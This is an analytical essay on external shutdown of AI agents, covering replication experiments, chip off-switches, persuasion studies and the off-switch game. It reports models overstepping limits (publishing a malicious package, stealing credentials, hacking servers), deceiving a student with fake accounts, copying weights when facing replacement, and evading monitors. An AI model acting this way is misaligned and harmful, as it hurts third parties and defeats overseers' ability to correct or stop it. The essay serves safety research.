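p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

Suppose a company runs 200 customer-support agents, and one of them seems to be issuing refunds against company policy. If the alarm is real, that agent would give away $20,000 unless stopped. Halting all 200 agents for the afternoon would cost $10,000 in lost work, while suspending the one session would cost $50. The company should halt everything only if it is at least 50% sure that the alarm is real, but it should suspend the session if it is even 0.25% sure. If suspending the session prevented only half of the harm, that threshold would rise to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but a gap this large between the two costs would not be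 surprising. The company can suspend the session on a faint suspicion, then investigate before doing anything more drastic.

Narrow stops work only if operators can identify what they want to stop. Anthropic could not do this in June, and OpenAI's responders could not do it at first on July 19. Narrow stops also do little about a fault that every copy of a model shares. Any user of Fable 5 could have tried the method that the Amazon researchers found, so suspending a few accounts would not have addressed the government's concern.

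Anthropic eventually found a narrower measure, which was to block one kind of request with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The classifier was ready only at the end of June, after the model had been offline for more than two weeks. Operators who want narrow stops in an emergency probably have to build them beforehand.

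### Conditions under which the argument holds

The argument works when the agent's host is known, someone detects the problem in time, the owner is willing to act, and the agent has no effects outside the owner's reach.

Yue knew which computer was running her agent, but a business with hundreds of agents may not know where each one is running. An opinion piece in TechInformed argues that most organizations can track their human users and system logins, but cannot tell which agent took an action or what privileges it had at the time. Businesses can reduce this problem by issuing an agent's credentials in a chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual kill switch for AI agents, describes revoking a credential along with every credential derived from it, including those the agent passed to its sub-agents. The operator can then cut off the sub-agents' access without having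 to find each one.

Detecting a problem in time is easier when an agent pauses for review. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticizes guidance on agentic AI for assuming that agents take discrete, reviewable actions, when their plans unfold over many steps, across tools and sub-agents. However, Perez cites a study of agents that drift gradually toward a violation, in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. Because agents work so fast, this warning would help an automatic circuit breaker more than a person on call. Drift is also easier to catch than deliberate concealment, which Anthropic's monitoring often missed in the simulated attacks.

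External stops are not enough if a system's owner refuses to use them, even when they work perfectly, and the law seldom gives anyone else the power to use them. In June, the US government had to use export controls because no US statute on AI gave it the power to halt a running system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven, of which three provide for stopping a system in operation. One of the three is the European Union's AI Act, but it leaves the stop to the company using the system and the people the company assigns to oversee it, and no public authority can invoke the stop.

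The last condition is the easiest for an agent to break during ordinary work. For example, revoking a chain of credentials doesn't disable a login the agent created for itself with another company. The coding agent met all four conditions until it opened its subscription with the testing service. After that, the developer could kill the process and suspend the cloud account but still receive a bill the following month.

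## Accounts, services and computers the operator does not control

The testing service keeps sending bills because its own computers keep the subscription active, whether or not the agent still exists. Other things an agent sets up can outlast its process in the same way.

| What remains | What keeps it going | Who can end it | Who would know to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job or program on an outside service | The service's computers | The service, or anyone with the login | The operator, if its logs show the agent setting it up |
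| An account the operator has never heard of | The provider's records | The provider | Usually nobody, until someone notices misuse |
| A rented server | Regular payment or free credit | The hosting company | Whoever pays the bill |
| An agent program that calls another company's model | An account with that company and a cheap computer | The model company, or the program's host | The model company, if it notices unusual use |
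| A copy of the model with its own agent program | Accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models | Whoever controls the machine | The machine's owner, if they notice |

An agent program needs a working model to adapt when someone obstructs it, for example by trying a second website when the first one blocks it.

The developer with the six servers could find most of what the agent left behind by reading its transcript and the cloud account's logs. This is harder if the agent signed up for a service with a username and email address that the developer never saw. Without those details, a support desk can do little with a request to close any account the agent may have opened.

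In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted against real people and organizations without authorization, and AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. But some of the agents had created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub disabled those accounts later, according to Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line*.

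The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in a separate set of AISI tests, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert at AISI. AISI would have been less likely to notice if the code had targeted someone else's systems.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

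On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. According to its prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

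The package was public for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model set up, and the model used them to get into the company's systems.

If Anthropic had ended the run right after the upload, the model could not have used those credentials. But the package would still have been on PyPI, and other people's machines would still have installed it. PyPI's own security systems removed it before Anthropic knew it existed. The model had also opened accounts with PyPI and a free email provider, and Anthropic could learn of those accounts only by reading the transcript.

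Removing the package did not undo the theft of the credentials, which only the company could replace. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records on July 23, and Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached first had not noticed anything. An organization that doesn't know its credentials were stolen has no reason to change them.

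Anthropic had a full record of what the agents did but still did not find every case quickly. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further cases of similar severity.

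Better monitoring would have shortened these delays. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

In July Anthropic took those statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It later withdrew that claim. When its researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

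The conditions were unusual, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out a cyberattack and had left off the safeguards that come with its public models. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is probably the most useful lesson for an operator, because blocking the upload would have been far easier than tracing 15 installations afterward. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%, so changing the model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

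Few agent systems offer a way to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over long periods. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, meaning tracing the decisions and side effects that followed from a bad record and reversing them. Benchmarks for these agents check whether an action was correct but don't test whether anyone could undo a wrong one.

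The survey mostly shows what researchers work on. A business may be able to restore a database from last night's backup without any special feature for agents, but a backup covers only the operator's own systems. Restoring one would not have removed the package from anyone else's machine.

### Whether a model can copy itself

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally cannot read its own weights. An agent can therefore copy its model only if it has access to the file that holds them. An agent that calls a hosted model from a customer's computer cannot do this, because the file is accessible only on the machines where the model runs.

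AISI's *RepliBench* uses 86 tasks to test the skills a model needs to copy itself. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there. When AISI introduced the tests in 2025, the best models could rent cloud computers and get weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would last.

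AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

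A real attempt would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the attempt would succeed 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it. The tasks are also simplified, and some use simulated payment companies and cloud providers. AISI describes the tasks as evidence about inability, because a model that fails them probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice.

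In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI capabilities, instructed agents to carry out the whole sequence, breaking into a vulnerable server and installing a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The models with published weights copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not, because the team accessed them over the internet, so these models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

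| Model driving the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |

Air and colleagues report rates excluding refusals, which suits a test of what models can do. The last column includes refusals and better reflects what happened when someone asked. Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025 and Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so most of the improvement came in nine months.

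The team also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Given one instruction, a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a rented machine in Canada broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next one reached a server in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then ended the experiment. Each copy had its own weights and needed nothing from the machine it came from, so "every copy must be disabled," as Air and colleagues write.

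The servers in these tests were easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no further defenses. The team also provided machines with suitable accelerators, which an agent on the open internet would have to find. So the results don't contradict AISI's judgment that success in real conditions was unlikely, though they make it less reassuring than it was in December 2025.

They also don't show that models copy themselves without instructions. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts as of its December report. However, Air and colleagues cite two experiments in which models tried to copy themselves. In one, over half of the tested models tried when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers constructed both situations, so whether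 the attempts count as spontaneous depends on how much prompting one allows. In the real break-ins of 2026, Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out.

Developers' safety policies now give replication less weight. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for models able to replicate, and that its 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

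Semafor reported that a bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026 would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice, and pointed out that a model might copy itself elsewhere first. A company could comply fully on its own servers and still be unable to shut down the copies in Finland and India.

### The hardware a copy needs

A copy of a large model needs specialized computers, which limits where it can run. The weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators. If a model has *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, and each accelerator has *M* bytes of memory, then the minimum number of accelerators is

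n = P × b / M, rounded up.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes per accelerator, it needs at least 14 accelerators (1,050 / 80 ≈ 13.1). The true number is higher, because the accelerators also need memory for the text they are working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the minimum to 7, usually with some loss of quality.

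An agent is unlikely to find 14 linked accelerators unused on an office network. It would have to rent them, which takes a lot of money, or take them from someone who would probably notice. Moving the 1.05-terabyte file is also conspicuous. The transfer takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and an unusual transfer alerted AISI's security team in July.

The constraint is much weaker for small models. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B ran on two 80-gigabyte accelerators and Qwen3.6-27B ran on one. Small models are also improving. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31.

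An agent can also install a different model instead of copying the one that drives it. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on a server, the resulting system was less capable than Opus 4.6, but it would have kept running after Anthropic cut off access to Opus 4.6. An operator who worries only about the theft of its own model's weights would overlook this.

An agent that buys access to a hosted model needs even less. Its own program is small enough to run on almost any computer, so it needs only an account and a way to pay. But it depends on a company that receives all its requests and can close its account at any moment. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a provider can cut off access worldwide in an evening.

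Hosted access is easier to end than a copy of the model, if the provider knows which account to close. The original operator may not know that the account exists, and to the provider it may look like any other small customer's. An agent with accounts at two providers could also continue until both cut it off.

### Proposals to extend the operator's reach

One way to deal with unknown accounts is to make agents identifiable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agent that would tie its actions to a person or company, much as a license plate ties a car to its owner. The system would verify someone's identity and then link it to a particular agent or its actions. An agent ID would hold this link along with other information, such as certificates stating which tools the agent may use. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private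 and release it only when necessary.

With such a system, the testing service would know that the coding agent's subscription belonged to the developer. Even without the login, the developer could ask the service to cancel everything linked to that agent. If the agents in Hugging Face's systems had carried IDs, Hugging Face could have found out within minutes whose they were.

IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and this is their main weakness. Identity information attached to content can also be removed, and an agent could leave its ID off and sign up as an ordinary person. Mythos 5 registered with PyPI through a free, disposable email address, and PyPI could have prevented this only by demanding proof of identity from human programmers too. IDs would probably work well for the coding agent, which had no reason to hide, but much less well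 for an agent trying to avoid attention. Chan and colleagues point out that rollback and tools for human intervention, by contrast, help an operator even if nobody else adopts them.

Cloud providers could also check their customers and cut off those who break the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists measures they can already take, such as suspending accounts, limiting a customer's accelerators or refusing to run an unlicensed model. Its main objection to them is that customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. Providers also cannot use these measures on computers that customers keep on their own premises.

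Customer identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a server in its own name. In the Palisade experiments, however, the copies ran on servers that the agents had broken into. The rightful customer of such a server would pass every identity check and be paying the bill, so the checks would not help unless the provider also watched for unusual activity.

Someone also needs the authority to make a provider act. Perez proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it. He would also let public authorities order an infrastructure-level stop in an emergency, which would help when the operator is unknown or refuses to cooperate. Such an order would have no force abroad unless other countries agreed to enforce it.

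A third group of proposals would build the shutdown mechanism into AI chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating license, according to Axios. It said countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential piece of the chip's work. The process goes as follows:

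1. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. The authorizer returns a signed license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to a stored usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls.

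The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get around the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A licensed chip stops unless someone renews its permission, while every other method described here requires somebody to discover a leftover and ask for its removal.

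But the licenses apply to chips, not to the programs that run on them. A data center that rents out accelerators would have valid licenses for all of them, so an agent that rented or broke into one of its servers would be running on authorized chips. The authorizer could stop the agent only by learning which chips it was using and letting their licenses lapse, which would also cut off anyone else who shared them. This might take days, because Petrie suggests making licenses last that long so a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. His main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, far more than the 14 that a copy of the trillion-parameter model needs.

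New chips also take years to replace old ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding licensing to some existing chips sooner, possibly within a year, by changing their firmware (the low-level software built into a chip). It predicted that attackers could get around this, but that doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult. Someone with 14 chips would not face that difficulty. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

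Even a perfect chip license would affect only programs that need their own accelerator. A nightly job, a malicious package or an agent program that calls a hosted model can run on an ordinary computer. The developer's subscription to the testing service would also continue, unless the service had asked for an agent ID when the agent signed up.

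## People who act for an agent or decide whether to stop it

An agent can also delegate work to people. Suppose the coding agent had hired a freelance programmer to rewrite the slowest tests and had sent her a password for the code repository. Killing the agent's process would not stop her. She would finish the work, upload it with the password and send an invoice.

The freelancer is a helper, meaning someone who carries out tasks for an agent, whether or not they know it is an agent. After the agent stops, a helper gets no new instructions but may still carry out earlier ones. The developer can end the arrangement by writing to her and changing the password, but only if they know she exists.

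A supporter is someone an agent has persuaded to take its side. Supporters can act without its instructions, so halting the agent may have little effect on what they do. They can argue for switching it back on, refuse to hand over a login or, with the right access, restart it themselves. An operator can revoke a supporter's access, but changing the person's mind takes evidence, argument or time.

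An agent may also persuade the person who can shut it down not to do so. Its programs, accounts and helpers then all remain active. They will stop only if somebody else has the authority to act, or if a shutdown triggers automatically.

### The maintainer and the student

In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, some agents created fake GitHub accounts, and one tried to recruit a helper by inventing supporters. AISI had placed agents running on seven models in a simulated computer network and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data. It counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined.

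In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that infecting a programmer's GitHub projects would give it control of a machine in the test. The programmer was a real person with no connection to AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the programmer's email address used a domain name that the agent had also found in the test network's records.

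The agent proposed a change to one of the projects, a network scanner called myNetwork, and hid code in the change that would install malware. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but it takes effect only when a maintainer, a person in charge of the project, accepts it. The agent therefore needed either the maintainer's approval or the maintainer's password, and it tried to get both. It emailed the maintainer and another developer, and some of the emails carried malicious downloads meant to steal GitHub credentials.

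Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the hidden code and posted a warning on GitHub. The agent replied that the change was harmless and edited the code. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to vouch for the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone," according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

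Perez separates the authority to stop a system from what he calls epistemic standing, which concerns whose knowledge counts in the decision. On GitHub, Demir had the knowledge and the maintainer had the authority. The invented engineer made Demir's correct warning look like the minority opinion in a three-person discussion.

If AISI had halted the agent right after Brandt's comment, the proposed change and her endorsement would have stayed on the project's page, and the maintainer could still have accepted the change a week later. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with. Ending that run would not have stopped the other agents either. One agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same test and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions.

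GitHub also suspended one of the agent's accounts during the tests, and the agent submitted an appeal to get it back. The agent was trying to persuade someone who had already stopped part of its activity and could undo that decision. Such appeals may be a common form of persuasion, since many outside services let customers contest a suspension in writing.

The test conditions were very different from ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents full internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people, and no dedicated monitor watched their actions in real time. Some agents also received instructions meant for an easier version of the test, which made them treat the intended solution as off limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because in some runs an agent with the necessary instructions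 behaved the same way.

In August, AISI could not say how far the model recognized it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed poor operational security, but also the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking the project even after someone told it its targets were real, and that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation.

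One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often agents could recruit people. The maintainer refused, but the public warning came from a student who happened to be looking for projects to work on. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### How persuasive models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well models persuade people in conversation, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the rise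 in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

To give the debaters an advantage, the team let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

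The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It replied almost instantly with messages of about 300 words, while debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims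 were false.

When the team surveyed the same people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect, and so had every effect on donations.

### What this means for a decision to stop an agent

None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to stop a system. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller matter than shutting down a company's agents, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are high. Their participants had also agreed to a conversation, while an operator can kill a process without having one. An operator will usually know more about the subject than the participants did, and AI's lead was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points for those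 at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 points for those at the 25th. The team also instructed the models to persuade, so the results measure how well models persuade when told to.

The effect fades over months, which doesn't protect an operator who may have only minutes or hours to act. The agent also has the advantage of speed. A responder who questions it about an alert could receive 300 words of specific, plausible explanation in a second, but checking those claims against the logs takes much longer. An operator who skips that check is in much the same position as the participants who couldn't recognize false claims.

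By a rough calculation, an agent's persuasion would matter most when a stop is highly disruptive and the decision is close, because lowering the operator's suspicion a little could then prevent it. The company with 200 customer-support agents should halt all of them only if it is at least 50% sure that an alarm is real. Suppose its manager is 55% sure, and the suspected agent's explanation lowers this by 13 points, about the size of AI's average effect on policy views. At 42%, the manager leaves everything running. The same explanation would not prevent the manager from suspending the single suspicious session, because that is worthwhile at 0.25%, so the agent would have to remove nearly all of the manager's suspicion. The 13 points are only a stand-in, since agreement with a policy differs from belief in an alarm, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them.

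Under OpenAI's new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless responders can confirm that the alert is false. The rule would offer much less protection if responders accepted the agent's own account as confirmation.

People may also decline to stop a system that has not tried to persuade them. Conitzer points out that a system that lets people shut it down is safe only if they can judge when to do so and then do it, and they may be tempted to keep its benefits. If they do shut it down, they may switch it back on with tighter restrictions. He also describes a society that comes to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for its survival. In his example the AI eventually shuts itself down, but the same dependence would make people very reluctant to shut it down themselves.

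Conitzer also considers persuasion. An AI that can only exchange text with people might still convince one of them to change the computers it runs on. His proposed AI has the goal of being shut down, so the designers would set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit to it triggers the shutdown. An AI able to manipulate people could surely get someone to open a web page, and would therefore shut itself down before doing anything worse. He admits that designers may misjudge which abilities are dangerous. The scheme also gives no protection against an AI that doesn't have the goal of being shut down.

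### Whether the law can deal with helpers and supporters

Someone who trusts external stops could answer that an agent's human helpers are easier to stop than most other things it leaves behind. Helpers have names and bank accounts. A court can order them to stop, an employer can dismiss them, and the police can arrest them if they break the law. Once the agent is off, nobody sends them instructions or pays them, and they can't do its work at its speed. The freelancer would very likely stop the same day if the developer wrote to her, but nobody could expect that of a program running on an unknown server.

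This is a good argument when the operator knows about the helpers and can reach them. An unwitting helper will generally stop once someone explains the situation. If the change to myNetwork had gone through, its maintainer would have been such a helper, and nobody would have needed a court to get the change removed. The users who had already installed it would have been a bigger problem.

The argument is weaker if a copy of the agent still runs on another server. The copy could keep writing to the freelancer, paying her and answering her questions, and she would have no way to know that the operator had shut down the original. Helpers can also make such a copy harder to find. A freelancer could rent a server in her own name and pass the cloud provider's identity checks with her real passport and credit card. She might believe the server was for an ordinary client.

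Supporters pose a similar problem when anyone can download a model's weights. Someone who believes the developer was wrong to withdraw the model can run a copy at home, possibly without breaking any law. One supporter with one machine is probably a small danger, much smaller than an agent that finds its own computers. The danger grows with the number of supporters and the equipment they control at work.

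The argument is weakest for the person who decides whether to stop the agent. A manager who believes an agent's false explanation and leaves it running has probably broken no law, since few rules oblige anyone to stop an AI system. The point about lost instructions doesn't apply, because the agent is still running and can give them. A court could eventually intervene, but if events moved as fast as in OpenAI's July incident, it would act only after the damage was done.

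Companies can reduce this risk by letting a second person stop the agent based on system records, without reading what the agent writes. An agent would then have to falsify the records as well as persuade someone. However, the second person will also stop some agents that had a good explanation. The coding agent may be right that the database is a leftover copy, and asking it is the quickest way to find out why it wants to delete anything.

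Operators will therefore keep listening to their agents, and a corrigible agent must not manipulate its operators in these conversations. The developer can check the agent's claim about the database by looking at when anyone last used it, but a responder with 1,200 agents to consider has no such simple check for most of what the agents write.

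## Why an agent's aims affect whether it can be stopped

Besides affecting whether its operator can believe what it writes, an agent's aims affect how much an external shutdown can stop, because that depends on what the agent did beforehand. When the developer kills the coding agent's process and suspends its cloud account, eight of the nine things it has running stop. If the agent had opened three more accounts with outside services, the same two steps would stop eight of twelve, or 67% instead of 89%.

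The coding agent opened its subscription to get the tests done. An agent that wanted to stay active would have a further reason to open outside accounts, and it would do best to open them early, before anyone suspected a problem. Here "wanted" means that the agent acts as if it wanted something, as in *The shutdown problem* by the philosopher Thornley (2024). Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to interfere, so whether it stops depends only on them. Once an agent knows about shutdown and can interfere with it, whether the agent stops also depends on what it wants.

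The usual reason to expect agents to want to keep running is that almost any goal is easier to achieve that way. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Conitzer quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the argument in terms of power, since an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is running and none otherwise. Researchers call the general idea that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful instrumental convergence. These intermediate goals include self-preservation, acquiring resources and keeping one's options open.

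### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that can disable its own off switch would choose not to. In the model, a human can switch a robot off, but the robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can announce its planned action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action is.

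Suppose, for illustration, that the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone, which equals the average loss the human prevents.

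People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This equals 4 when e = 1/3, and when e is larger the robot does better by bypassing the human. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 behaves differently.

| Human's error rate | Unsure robot waits | Unsure robot acts | Certain robot waits | Certain robot acts |
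|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never the worse choice for a robot, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring to a rational human and loses by deferring to anyone else. The researchers don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch.

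The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. In the example, if the human blocks a share *b* of good actions and lets through a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 8(1 − b) − 4m. The robot therefore also stops deferring to a human who never lets a bad action through but blocks more than half of the good ones. It makes sense for operators to pause an agent whenever they are unsure, as OpenAI now expects its responders to do after a severe alert, but each needless pause gives an agent that reasons like this robot less reason to accept the next one.

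People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic choices. With the figures above, waiting is the robot's better choice until β reaches about 19. At that point the human blocks the good action 37% of the time and allows the bad one 26% of the time, so the robot can tolerate frequent errors.

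A robot needs some uncertainty about what people want, but one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance in a more general version of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences will disable its switch.

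The model generously assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the human, and that the human's decision is its only source of information about that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with information the human lacks sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. If the coding agent has checked the database and found that it is a leftover copy, it can predict that the developer, who hasn't checked, will stop it unnecessarily.

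### Thornley's first theorem

The robot in the off-switch game at least wants to help. Thornley considers agents with almost any preferences. He puts an agent in a situation with a shutdown button, where it can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These choices change only the chance that someone presses the button, so interfering costs the agent nothing. He then makes six assumptions about the agent:

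1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. It predicts what would happen at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.
4. It is indifferent when probability moves between outcomes that it likes equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
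6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

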